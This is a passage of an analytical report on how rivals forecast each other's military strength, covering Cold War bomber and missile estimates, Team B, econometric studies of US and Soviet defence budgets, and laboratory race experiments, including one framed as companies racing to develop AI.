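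The dates do not support this. U-2s first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956, four months after the forecast of 700, and later forecasts were lower. The agency's official history of the U-2, CIA (1992), records that photographs from the July flights covered nine long-range bomber bases and showed no Bisons at any of them.

According to the history, these photographs settled the question, but the forecasts took two more years to come down. The table gives successive forecasts for 1960. The first comes from the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957). *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, by the president's son, compares the next two, and the last is from the State Department's text of the August 1960 estimate. All but the first include tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight.

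| Date of estimate | Soviet heavy bombers in 1960 |
|---|---|
| 1956 | about 800 |
| 1957 | 400–600 |
| 1958 | 100–200 |
| August 1960 (strength that summer) | 135 |

If we take the midpoint of each range as the estimate, the analysts corrected 45 per cent of their error in 1957 and 96 per cent of the remaining error in 1958. As with missiles, they corrected a larger share as their evidence improved.

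The CIA's estimators could have corrected their bomber forecast sooner. By May 1957 they knew that the Soviet Union had 65 to 85 heavy bombers in service, but they had forecast about 220 for that summer. They acknowledged that the programme had "again lagged behind our estimates". They advised against an immediate correction because they expected better evidence within months and did not want to revise one part of the military forecast by itself. Waiting was reasonable, but it kept in force a forecast that they doubted.

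The analysts were also wrong about which bombers the Soviet Union would build. In 1956 they forecast 700 heavy bombers and 700 jet medium bombers for mid-1959, a total of 1,400. In August 1960 they put the force at 135 heavy and 1,100 medium aircraft, a total of 1,235. Their forecast of the total was nearly right, but most of the aircraft were medium bombers, which suited a war in Europe or Asia. Their last correction made the forecast for heavy aircraft slightly too low. In 1960 they expected 140 heavy bombers and tankers in mid-1962, but by then the CIA had raised its figure to between 170 and 200.

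The United States began to respond before the July 1955 air show, where the analysts first saw the Bear. That spring it was already debating the Soviet bombers it knew about, and the Air Force ordered Boeing to speed up production of the B-52 heavy bomber by 35 per cent. Time reported that this would provide 500 aircraft by 1958 instead of 1959. In 1956 the government raised the planned rate again, to a peak of 20 a month, according to the New Zealand newspaper Press (1956).

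The defence secretary, Charles Wilson, called the Senate's attempt to add money for the Air Force "phony" and said the Bison was vastly inferior to the B-52, according to Papers Past's *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*, a June 1956 news report. The Senate still voted almost a billion dollars more than the government had asked for, on top of a defence budget of about 35 billion.

The U-2 photographs then helped the White House refuse Air Force requests for additional B-52s. Because the flights were secret, the White House could not explain its refusals, and the evidence corrected the beliefs only of the officials who saw it, not of the politicians who voted on the budget. When the CIA lowered its figures for the Bison in November 1956, some members of Congress suspected that the White House had ordered the cut to hold down spending.

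### The missile build-up of the 1960s

In the next decade the analysts' estimates were too low. Garthoff writes that Soviet ICBMs levelled off at 209 launchers from 1963 to 1965. A new build-up then raised the total to 1,450 in 1971, an average increase of about 207 a year.

The October 1963 forecast of at least 250 Soviet launchers in mid-1965 was too high. If the build-up was steady, the Soviet Union had about 1,040 launchers in 1969, so the forecast of at most 700 for that year was too low by at least 340. The same analysts, using the same evidence, overestimated Soviet forces during a pause and underestimated the build-up that followed.

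After two years at 209 launchers, every backward-looking rule forecasts 209 again, so none could have predicted the increase. Once the number grows by 207 a year, a static forecast stays 207 launchers too low, an adaptive forecast with a gain of 0.5 ends up 414 too low, and an extrapolative forecast with θ = 1 is wrong only in the first year. An underestimate that lasts for years therefore looks more like static or adaptive forecasting.

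However, the analysts again reasoned about Soviet aims rather than simply following such a rule, and this time they concluded that Soviet leaders would settle for a smaller force than America's. In 1965 McNamara said publicly that the Soviet Union had stopped trying to match American numbers.

Garthoff notes that, with rare exceptions, the estimators did not consider that Soviet plans might be partly a reaction to American ones, which may explain the mistake. In 1961 the United States had ordered far more missiles than the Soviet Union had. A forecast that was rational in the strict sense would have had to include the Soviet response.

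In a 1974 *Foreign Policy* article, "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", the strategist Albert Wohlstetter used these underestimates to argue against the whole idea of an arms race. He compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress since the early 1960s with the missiles and bombers the Soviet Union later deployed. Most of the roughly fifty forecasts were too low, usually even at the top of the range. Meanwhile, American spending on strategic forces had been falling in real terms. Wohlstetter concluded that the missile gap was a short exception to a long run of underestimates, and that exaggerated fears of the Soviet Union had not been driving up American spending.

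His comparison is strong evidence that the forecasts were biased in those years, but weaker evidence of a general tendency to underestimate, for three reasons.

The years he chose cover a single Soviet build-up, and cautious forecasts made during a build-up will be too low. In 1979 a critic in The New York Review of Books reviewed twenty years of predictions, a period that included the missile gap, and found that the record was strong evidence against the alarms being raised at the time.

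The fifty forecasts also provide far fewer than fifty separate tests. Forecasts made in 1963, 1964 and 1965 for the end of the decade could all be wrong because of one Soviet decision to build.

Wohlstetter counted missiles and bombers but not the defences against them, and the Americans overestimated Soviet defences. In the 1960s some American analysts feared that a network of Soviet sites near Tallinn, in Estonia, could shoot down missiles, but it turned out to be a defence against aircraft. The United States gave the fear of Soviet missile defences as one reason for putting several warheads on each of its missiles.

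American behaviour in these years partly supports Wohlstetter's view that there was no spiral. The United States stopped adding launchers in 1967 and did not start again when the Soviet Union caught up. It added warheads instead. This could mean that the American reaction to Soviet missiles was weak, or that low forecasts had kept it weak until the warhead programme was under way.

### What Team B got wrong

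Wohlstetter's article helped persuade critics of the CIA to ask for a second opinion. In 1976 CIA director George H. W. Bush let three groups of outside experts study the secret evidence on Soviet forces. The group that became known as Team B, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet strategy and aims. It concluded that the CIA had chronically underestimated Soviet military power and mistaken an offensive policy for a defensive one.

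Team B wrote that the Soviet Union might have produced 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. Team B also suspected the Soviet Union of developing new ways to find American submarines without listening for them. Analysts had found no such system in service, but Team B suggested that one might exist undetected. The missile-gap estimators had reasoned the same way about launch sites they could not find.

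Garthoff later judged that almost all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimates were wrong, and that its corrections always made the threat look greater. Pipes disagreed. In 2003 he said evidence had since shown that Soviet nuclear strategy did differ from America's, which was what his group had been asked to assess.

The political scientist Richard Betts suggests how both men could be partly right. Soviet plans for fighting a nuclear war were indeed offensive, but there were many signs that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid such a war at almost any cost. Team B drew conclusions about the leaders' wishes from evidence about their plans.

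The alarm continued after the exercise ended. Pavel Podvig writes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, but it had fewer than half that many. The "window of vulnerability" was the period in which Soviet missiles would supposedly be able to destroy most American ICBMs in their silos. Podvig concludes that it never existed. The Reagan administration cited the danger to argue for a new missile, the MX, and then installed it in existing silos of the kind it had called vulnerable.

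In 1976, Team B urged forecasters to raise their estimates, which had been too low for a decade. The timing was unlucky, because the CIA later estimated that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed at about that time.

### Soviet spending after the slowdown

The Soviet government did not publish an honest defence budget, so the CIA counted Soviet soldiers and weapons and worked out what they would cost. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence, from 6 to 8 per cent to 11 to 13 per cent. It did so mainly because it had discovered that Soviet weapons cost more roubles than it had thought. The number of weapons in the estimate barely changed, and the revision implied that the Soviet economy was less efficient than the agency had believed. Many people nevertheless took it as news of a larger Soviet military.

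The CIA's revision of how fast Soviet military spending was growing mattered more for a race. Until the early 1980s the agency thought that spending was growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In 1983 it told Congress that growth had been only about 2 per cent a year since 1976 and that purchases of weapons had hardly grown.

A small error in a growth rate becomes a large error in the level if nobody corrects it for seven years. Suppose a forecaster in 1976 had projected that spending would grow by 4.5 per cent a year. The forecast for 1983 would be 36 per cent above the 1976 level. If spending actually grew by 2 per cent a year, it would be only 15 per cent above that level, and the forecast would be about 18 per cent too high.

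The analysts had some excuse for noticing the slowdown late. They could count a weapon only after it appeared, and purchases often dip when factories switch models, so a real slowdown looked at first like one of these dips. They needed several years of flat purchases to tell the two apart, and a forecaster should wait for more evidence when signals are noisy.

Not everyone accepted the revision. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which works for the Pentagon, agreed that growth had slowed but argued that weapons purchases had picked up again by 1983. The economists William Lee and Steven Rosefielde thought the CIA was missing improvements in the quality of Soviet weapons and that spending had grown much faster than the agency estimated. Franklyn Holzman, another economist, thought the CIA made the Soviet effort look too large when it expressed Soviet spending in dollars, because it priced millions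 of poorly paid conscripts at American wages.

The dispute is hard to settle even now, because Soviet prices were set by officials and said little about what anything cost to produce.

American defence budgets grew by about half in real terms between 1980 and 1985, and the Reagan administration defended them partly by pointing to years of faster Soviet growth. The CIA's revision in 1983 did not reverse the increases. Supporters of the build-up could answer that the Soviet Union was still buying large numbers of missiles, tanks and aircraft each year, as the CIA had stressed. Slower growth did not shrink the Soviet arsenal, but it should have lowered forecasts of its future size. Those forecasts mattered for the orders the United States was placing, because new weapons take years to arrive.

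### The German atomic bomb

There were good reasons at first to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and by 1940 it controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and a plant in Norway that made heavy water, which was useful for reactor research. In 1942 some leaders of the American project thought Germany might be a year ahead.

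That same year the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and handed the research over to civilians. The work continued on a small scale, and German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Americans did so in Chicago in December 1942.

The Americans could not see that their German rival had stopped. An adaptive forecaster revises a belief only when a signal arrives, however much weight it gives new signals, so German secrecy preserved an estimate that had been reasonable in 1940. Keeping that estimate was also prudent, because if Hitler alone had had the bomb, the consequences would have been so bad that even a small chance of it justified a very large effort.

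Better evidence came gradually. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no large bomb programme. In November an American mission called Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg that showed German work was still at the laboratory stage. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project around this time because he had joined it only to deter Germany. Almost all of his colleagues stayed. The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

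By late 1944 the United States had already built most of the atomic bomb factories, which accounted for most of the project's cost of about two billion dollars. Stopping would have saved little, and the government had other reasons to finish, including the war with Japan and possible rivalry with the Soviet Union. The mistaken belief about Germany can explain why the project started so urgently but not why it continued.

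The Americans underestimated their next nuclear rival. In 1948 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably test its first bomb in mid-1953, but the test took place in August 1949.

### Where the pattern holds and where it fails

The table sets these errors against the prediction that backward-looking forecasts run low while a rival speeds up and high after it slows.

| Estimate | What the rival was doing | Error | As predicted? |
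|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet manpower, early 1950s | Growing | Too low | Yes |
| Soviet manpower, late 1950s | Shrinking | Too high | Yes |
| Soviet ICBMs, late 1960s | Growing fast | Too low | Yes |
| Soviet military spending after 1976 | Slowing | Too high | Yes |
| German bomb, 1942–44 | Stalled after an early lead | Too high | Yes, but few signals arrived |
| First Soviet atomic test | Hurrying in secret | Too late | Yes, but few signals arrived |
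| Soviet heavy bombers, 1955–57 | Starting from almost nothing | Too high | No |
| Soviet ICBMs, 1957–61 | Starting from almost nothing | Too high | No |

Eight errors chosen because people remember them cannot prove a rule, but in both failures the rival had just displayed a new weapon and had no record of producing it in quantity. With little to project from, forecasters relied on what they thought the rival ought to want. They did the same in the 1960s, but that time their estimates were too low because they thought the Soviet Union would be content with less.

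Some errors came from forecasters not learning from their earlier estimates. Garthoff writes that between 1946 and 1952, American estimates of the Soviet ability to attack usually placed the worst danger a year and a half to two years ahead. As the years passed without an attack, the forecasters moved the date later and kept the same interval.

Caution also pushed estimates up. The estimators believed that an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean some extra insurance, so they leaned towards the worst plausible case. The planners who used their figures also hedged. In the earlier hedging example, a planner whose rival might end up with anywhere from 100 to 600 missiles builds 500. If cautious analysts report only the upper half of that range, 350 to 600, the planner will build 550. Neither the analysts nor the planner has misread a signal. The extra 50 missiles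 come from hedging twice against the same danger.

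## Did superpower defence budgets follow adaptive or rational expectations?

Defence budgets show how a government acted on the beliefs about its rival recorded in its intelligence estimates. In the 1980s, political scientists tried to work backwards from American and Soviet defence spending to the forecasts that could have produced it.

### What each rule predicts

Let u(t) be American spending in year t and s(t) Soviet spending. Suppose that the United States spends a + bE(t), where E(t) is its forecast of s(t). If that forecast is adaptive with gain λ, substituting the adaptive rule into the spending rule gives

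u(t) = λa + λb·s(t−1) + (1 − λ)u(t−1)

Under adaptive expectations, last year's Soviet and American budgets are enough to predict this year's American one. An adaptive forecaster would ignore diplomatic hostility even if it also helped predict a Soviet build-up.

A rational forecaster would use it. Suppose that Soviet spending follows

s(t) = m + 0.8s(t−1) + 3h(t−1) + a surprise

where h is an index of hostility. The rational forecast is everything on the right except the surprise, so with b = 0.5 the United States spends

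u(t) = a + 0.5m + 0.4s(t−1) + 1.5h(t−1)

In the American equation, the coefficients on Soviet spending and hostility are each half as large as in the Soviet equation. A researcher can estimate both equations and check whether multiplying one pair of coefficients by a single number gives the other pair. The surprise should not affect American spending in the same year, because nobody could have foreseen it.

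The check can fail even if forecasts are rational. Hostility might make Americans spend more whatever they expect of Soviet budgets, and the coefficients would then be out of proportion. As Smith points out, researchers can only test a reaction model together with their choices about measures, time lags and the form of the equations. A failed test therefore does not show whether the model or one of those choices was wrong.

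The check can also pass when forecasts are not rational. If hostility has no effect, a rational United States with b = 0.5 spends 0.4 units more for each extra unit the Soviet Union spent last year. So does a United States with static expectations and b = 0.4. Their budgets could match for decades and would differ only if Soviet behaviour changed. If each year's Soviet spending began to depend half as strongly on the year before, the rational response would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, while the static response would stay at 0.4.

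A researcher can learn even less from steady growth, because an adaptive forecast then stays a fixed amount below the rival's actual spending. If that gap is 8 units and b = 0.4, American spending is always 3.2 units lower than it would be with correct forecasts. A country that forecasts perfectly but wants slightly fewer weapons would spend the same amount.

### The missing reaction

Researchers had to show that the United States reacted to Soviet spending before they could say how it forecast that spending. Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, tested twelve pairs of countries that scholars commonly described as racing. In most pairs, one country's past spending did not help predict the other's beyond what the other's own past spending already predicted. In the rest, Richardson's equations did not fit.

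In the doctoral dissertation *A Cybernetic Model of the U.S. Defense Expenditure Policy-Making Process*, Marra (1984) listed six studies that found no American reaction to Soviet military spending, whether they looked at total spending or at yearly changes. Marra thought this hard to believe because defence secretaries kept telling Congress that the Soviet threat was the reason for their budgets.

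A test like that of Majeski and Jones can miss a real reaction to a rival's spending. If the United States learns slowly, with a gain of 0.1 and b = 0.5, the equation for adaptive forecasts gives a response of only 0.05 to last year's Soviet spending and 0.9 to its own past spending. In noisy data, a researcher would probably detect only the response to past American spending and conclude that the Pentagon sets its budget by habit. Yet if Soviet spending rose by 10 units and stayed there, American spending would eventually rise by 5.

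The test can also fail to detect a reaction based on accurate forecasts. If American officials learn this year that the Soviet Union will spend more next year, they can raise their own budget to take effect at the same time. Past Soviet spending then doesn't predict the American increase. If they raise the budget a year earlier, the United States appears to have moved first, and a researcher may conclude that the Soviet Union was reacting to American spending.

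Majeski followed the 1981 tests with a 1984 article on the part expectations played in American and Soviet arms purchases, and then with *Expectations and Arms Races* (1985). In *Sophisticated Reaction in the U.S.-Soviet Arms Race: Evidence of Rational Expectations* (1988), John Williams and Michael McGinnis used "sophisticated reaction" to mean that officials respond to what they expect a rival to do as well as to what it has already done.

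### Evidence for rational expectations

McGinnis and Williams (1989) extended this work in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry* with a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from the past values of all of them. Their variables were American and Soviet military spending, diplomatic hostility and American economic output. They conclude in the abstract that the two countries each behaved approximately like a single rational state with rational expectations of the other.

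Neither government was a single forecaster. According to the summary of a 1988 research grant to Indiana University, where McGinnis worked (reproduced on the grants website Grantome), officials, politicians and interest groups in each country compete over policy with different expectations of the threat and the economic cost. All of them work hard to learn what the rival will do next, so the resulting policy could be better informed than any one of them. Muth made a similar argument about firms, but during the missile gap few people listened to the most accurate forecasters.

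McGinnis and Williams also found that both countries' budgets went through cycles after an unexpected shock, and that the American cycle was shorter. Governments with correct forecasts can go into cycles too, although in the worked race earlier only the sides that projected trends did. For example, a government that buys a whole generation of bombers within a few years will later have to replace them all within a few years. The cycles are therefore weak evidence about how either side formed its beliefs.

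Unequal cycles also distort simpler tests. Suppose that American spending peaks every 8 years and Soviet spending every 12, and that both peak in the same year. Both fall over the next four years, but between the twelfth and sixteenth years American spending rises while Soviet spending falls. A test of whether the budgets move together would produce opposite results for these two periods.

The finding of rational expectations also rests on little data. If each equation in a model with five variables uses four years of history, it has 21 coefficients to estimate, and the Cold War lasted little more than forty years. In tests of this kind, the starting hypothesis is usually that expectations are rational, and with so few years of data the tests will often fail to reject it even when it is false.

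Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, compared rational expectations with two simpler explanations. Under bureaucratic routine, a state keeps doing what it did before. Under reciprocity, it returns the treatment it receives. In this report's terms, pure routine means a reaction strength of zero, and reciprocity resembles the static rule, since the state responds to its rival's last move.

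They argued that earlier studies had measured behaviour badly, misspecified their equations and mostly left out China. Leaving out a third country can make one rival seem to react to the other when it doesn't, or hide a real reaction. Marra's list of 95 crises that concerned both superpowers includes the Soviet–Chinese border clashes of 1969. If some Soviet forces were meant for China, an analyst who looked only at the two superpowers would try to explain those forces by American behaviour.

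Goldstein and Freeman, who added China, write in their abstract that all three powers followed a fairly stable mixture of routine and reciprocity. This weakens the case that Cold War behaviour in general reflected rational expectations. It does not directly overturn McGinnis and Williams's result, because Goldstein and Freeman studied how the powers behaved towards one another, which is broader than what they spent.

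### Reacting to an estimate

Officials in Washington had only their government's estimates of Soviet spending, and Ostrom and Marra (1986) built their test around those estimates in *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*.

Marra's earlier dissertation divided each American budget into four decisions: how much the armed services requested, the president proposed, Congress voted and the Pentagon spent. Marra assumed that the people at each step attend to a few matters in order of urgency, starting with American casualties in combat. For fiscal years 1947 to 1980, Marra found that the services, the president and Congress all responded to the strategic balance and to crises. Changes in Soviet spending affected only the last step, where the Pentagon matched them one for one.

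It is odd that Soviet budgets influenced only the department that had to spend money already voted. Marra was suspicious of the Soviet figures and suggested that an index of what American planners thought of the threat would work better.

Marra's statistical method also calls for some caution. It attributes as much of the change in spending as possible to casualties, then attributes what is left to the next group of factors, and so on. Any effect that several factors share is therefore credited to the earliest one. Marra acknowledged that this could bias the results, but thought bias might be "a small price to pay" for estimates precise enough to reveal an American response. An ordinary regression on all the factors at once fitted the record of appropriations just as well. Its typical error was 2.23 billion dollars, against 2.26 billion for Marra's model and about 10 billion for a forecast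 of no change. A good fit therefore could not show which account of the decisions was right.

Ostrom and Marra kept the idea of several steps and added a new estimate of Soviet spending and a measure of public opinion. They concluded that the United States did react to estimated Soviet spending, and that this reaction directly caused "a very substantial portion" of the increases in American military spending after 1978, though their abstract gives no figure. Their sources include the separate yearly editions of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's figures on world military spending, which show what the government published at the time, before later corrections.

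Replacing the estimates of Soviet spending with a later, more accurate series would give a different answer. Suppose the United States spends 0.5 units more for each extra unit of estimated Soviet spending. Suppose also that the true Soviet figures differ from the estimates by random amounts that are unrelated to the estimates and vary just as much. A researcher who compares US budgets with the true figures will find a reaction of only 0.25, which may be too small to distinguish from zero in a short series.

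Errors that run in one direction have the opposite effect and make the reaction look stronger than it is. Suppose that estimated Soviet spending rises by 4.5 units a year and true spending by 2, close to the growth rates the CIA reported before and after its 1983 revision. The United States responds to the estimate by adding 2.25 units a year, a reaction strength of 0.5. A researcher who compares the American increase with the true Soviet increase will find a reaction strength of about 1.1, more than twice the real one. The overestimate accounts for 1.25 of the 2.25 units, so more than half of the American increase is investment overshoot.

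Ostrom and Marra's result bears on overshoot. If the United States was reacting to estimates of Soviet spending after 1978, and the CIA was right in 1983 that those estimates had been growing too fast, then some of the American build-up was a response to Soviet weapons that did not exist. How much depends on how strongly the United States actually reacted and on the estimates of Soviet spending, which are still disputed. *A mathematical model of arms races* (2025) also treats a country's true strength and its estimated strength as separate quantities that change over time.

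Other research supports the view that the United States reacted to Soviet military spending. Becker (1980), in the RAND paper *CIA estimates of Soviet military expenditure*, wrote that the CIA's estimates had an important causal bearing on American military spending. Hartley and Russett (1992), in *Public Opinion and the Common Defense*, found that changes in public opinion consistently affected American military spending. Soviet spending mattered more than opinion, whether they measured it directly or by the gap between the two countries, and the federal deficit mattered less than opinion.

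None of these studies rules out the possibility that officials used the estimates mainly to justify budgets they already wanted. A downward revision tests this better than a rise, because a government that reacts to the estimates should spend less when they fall. American budgets did not fall after the 1983 revision. The last federal budget Ostrom and Marra cite is for 1984, which is too early to show whether the revision had any effect.

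### One weapon at a time

Aboughoushe argued in 1992 that an arms race consists of smaller races over particular weapons, so total spending may be the wrong measure. Aboughoushe combined game theory, gradual adjustment and rational expectations in one model and tested it on yearly counts of nuclear warheads, choosing for each weapon the years in which it mattered most to planners.

| Warheads | Years | Result |
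|---|---|---|
| On ICBMs | 1960–71 | Strong interaction, but unequal between the two sides |
| On submarines | 1972–87 | Action and reaction |
| All strategic warheads | 1967–84 | No interaction |

A country's total number of weapons can hide a reaction that is clear within one category. Suppose the United States adds 50 submarine warheads in response to every 100 the Soviet Union adds, while retiring a similar number of bomber weapons because the aircraft are old. The American total hardly changes, so an analyst who looks only at the total finds no response.

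The evidence for the smaller races is thin, because the ICBM test covers only 12 years and the submarine test 16. With 12 independent pairs of yearly figures, a simple correlation must reach about 0.58 to pass the usual significance test, so a moderate reaction could easily go unnoticed. A correlation can also suggest a reaction that did not happen, because two growing arsenals will be strongly correlated even if neither government pays attention to the other.

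Aboughoushe's results also give little evidence about which forecasting rule the superpowers followed. The model assumes rational expectations, so finding interaction between the superpowers does not show that adaptive forecasts would have fitted worse.

### Was there an action-reaction race at all?

Some critics think that studies found no strong reaction in the budgets because there wasn't one. Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, argued that each country's arms policy followed its own internal demands. In *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) reject the idea that American weapons programmes drove Soviet ones. They do not deny that the two sides influenced each other, but they dispute the claim that American restraint would have brought Soviet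 restraint, for which they found no evidence.

They quote Harold Brown, the defence secretary, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". They also cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which concluded that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons it built depended mostly on the needs of its own arms industry. Part of their evidence comes from interviews with former American officials. These officials know the decisions at first hand, but they have an interest in denying that programmes they supported provoked the Soviet Union.

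The critics also point to the late 1960s, when Soviet spending on strategic forces was rising and American spending was falling. That does not rule out a slow reaction, because a Soviet reply to the American missile orders of 1961 would have taken several years to design and build, and would have appeared just as American spending came down. A history written for the Pentagon in 1981, which Trachtenberg and colleagues themselves cite, found that neither country built its forces only in direct and immediate reaction to the other, and described "complex patterns of mutual influence."

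Some of the dispute is over what counts as an arms race. An essay reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2021) accepts that each superpower had identified the other as its main enemy and watched that enemy's weapons programmes almost desperately, but denies that this made the rivalry an arms race.

Brown's remark concerns Soviet behaviour and Ostrom and Marra's findings concern American behaviour, so both can be true. If the United States reacted to the Soviet Union but the Soviet Union did not respond, spending could not spiral, but American misjudgments would still have cost money. With b = 0.8, a lasting overestimate of 5 units raises a side's spending by only 4 units if its rival does not respond, compared with about 11 in the earlier race, where the rival did.

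## How do people behave in experimental races?

Experimenters can control what each player in a race knows about the other, run the same race many times and pay players for stating accurately what they expect. This lets them test how players act when they judge a rival differently, which defence budgets cannot show for governments. The players are mostly students or online volunteers racing for small sums, so their choices are better evidence of how people reason in a race than of how much a government would spend.

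### Safe and unsafe moves

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants to play rival companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously choose either Safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moves them forward 1.5 steps and pays more immediately. After the fifth round and each later one, the race has a one in five chance of ending. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 units of money, worth £2, and players who tie get 50 each.

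Unsafe moves put the winner, but not the loser, at risk of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. A winner that always played Unsafe faces the maximum risk, and one that played Unsafe in half of the rounds faces half of it. The researchers set the maximum at 10, 60 or 90 per cent for different groups.

Even at the highest setting, a single Unsafe move can pay off. If both players stay Safe for nine rounds, each earns 59 units, 9 from the rounds and 50 from half the prize. If one of them instead plays Unsafe once, that player faces a 10 per cent risk of a setback but otherwise wins the whole prize, and can expect about 99 units.

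Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. In the main analysis, which covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk.

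In the 10 per cent setting, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64 per cent. Players may therefore respond to risk when it is low enough, but the groups also differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group, against 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group. In analyses that controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk attitude, the difference between the settings was not statistically significant.

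The rival's last move predicted behaviour much better. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time did so about 70 per cent of the time after the rival played Unsafe. This result is from exploratory analyses, which the researchers designed after their predictions failed. In another model, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance.

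The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe play is weaker, although the paper takes its title from this finding. When both players had just played Safe, being one step behind raised a player's chance of choosing Unsafe, for example from 50 to 57 per cent. This link was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). But among players who had just played Unsafe, those ahead were somewhat more likely than those behind to do so again.

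Copying a rival's last move does not reveal which kind of expectations a player has. A player with static expectations would react to that move, but doing so can also be rational in this game. Fernández Domingos and Han compare four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's previous move after starting either Safe or Unsafe. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the only equilibrium among them is for both players to start Safe and then copy.

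The players also could not misjudge their rival's capability, because they could see its last move, position in the race, earnings and accumulated risk. The experiment therefore shows how people react to recent moves, but not what they do when they wrongly believe that a rival is ahead. The researchers waited until after the race to ask players what they had expected of their rivals, and collected the answers as free text.

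### Leaders and laggards in patent races

Falling behind has a different effect when catching up costs money. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran 470 races among 94 participants in Montreal. In each race, two players competed to be the first to collect 16 points of knowledge and win 20 units of money. Each round, a player could buy nothing, 1 point for 0.2 units or 2 points for 0.8 units. If both bought something, each got an extra point because some knowledge spilled over between them. Before each decision, players saw both sides' past choices, knowledge and costs.

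In equilibrium, tied players each buy 2 points a round. A player who is at least 2 points ahead buys 1 point a round, and the rival gives up. The table compares this prediction with what players bought on average. In long races both players started with 0 to 4 points, and in short races with 8 to 12. The comparison is rough because the averages include rounds with a gap of 1 point, where equilibrium players vary their choices at random.

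| Position at the start of the round | Prediction | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Players invested most when they were level and least when they were behind, as the theory predicts. But laggards kept spending on races they were likely to lose, even though they could see their position. Players who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time. Laggards learned to give up more readily with experience. In sessions that began with long races, their average purchase fell from 1.10 points in the first half to 0.95 in the second, and in sessions that began with short races it fell from 0.97 to 0.59.

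In a close race, even players who follow the equilibrium exactly over-race and waste money, though neither holds a mistaken belief. Two such players who both start from zero would earn 10.4 units between them, compared with 16.8 if they coordinated.

Kassab and Xie also found that players invested more after a round in which knowledge had spilled over, which they interpret as the free knowledge giving players an incentive to invest. But knowledge spills over only when both players have invested, so the players may instead have been reacting to their rival's last move.

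In Zizzo's 2002 patent race experiment, players could not be sure how much progress their investment would bring. According to Kassab and Xie's review, leaders did not invest more than followers, and players did not respond to the size of the gap as theory predicted. Luck may explain part of the difference, since a lead is less decisive when progress is uncertain.

In Kassab and Xie's race, a laggard must pay for every point, so it can save money by dropping out. In the race where players choose between Safe and Unsafe development, an Unsafe move earns money at once, and its risk matters only if the player wins. Laggards in that race have little to lose by gambling, like the weaker teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

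### Weapons that the rival cannot see

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, hid one side's capability from the other. In their game, two students earn a few Australian dollars in each of 12 rounds, and each can spend one dollar a round on a weapon. A player can also strike for 1.50 dollars. If the striker has more weapons, the victim loses everything they have earned so far and nine tenths of what they would earn later. If the two have equal numbers, the strike ruins both, and if the striker has fewer, it ruins only the striker.

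The students both armed and struck, even though a strike costs money and earns none. Players who cared only about money, and knew that their rivals did too, would have done neither. In 29 pairs each player could see how many weapons the other had, and in another 29 neither could.

| | Visible weapons | Hidden weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a strike | 13 | 3 |
| Average spending on weapons (Australian dollars) | 7.22 | 7.60 |
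| Average spending in pairs with no strike | 10.38 | 7.96 |

Hiding the weapons made strikes much rarer. With visible weapons, one side got ahead in 17 pairs and a strike followed in 13 of them, nine times immediately. With hidden weapons, one side got ahead in 16 pairs and nobody struck. Three strikes occurred in other hidden-weapon pairs. They ruined both players, and one of the strikers said afterwards that it had been a mistake.

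Average spending was almost the same in the two groups, but the averages are hard to interpret because a strike ends the pair's arms race. When weapons were visible, almost half of the strikes came in the second round, before either side could spend much. Among pairs that avoided a strike, those with visible weapons spent about 30 per cent more. These pairs may have been unusual, though, because in 12 of the 16, both players bought a weapon in every round, so neither ever got ahead.

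Players whose weapons were hidden received no signals about each other's arsenals, so their spending must have depended on what they expected beforehand. Abbink and colleagues did not ask about those expectations. The players may have overestimated their rivals, or they may have judged them correctly and spent to guard against a small chance of ruin. Either explanation could also apply to McNamara's missile orders.

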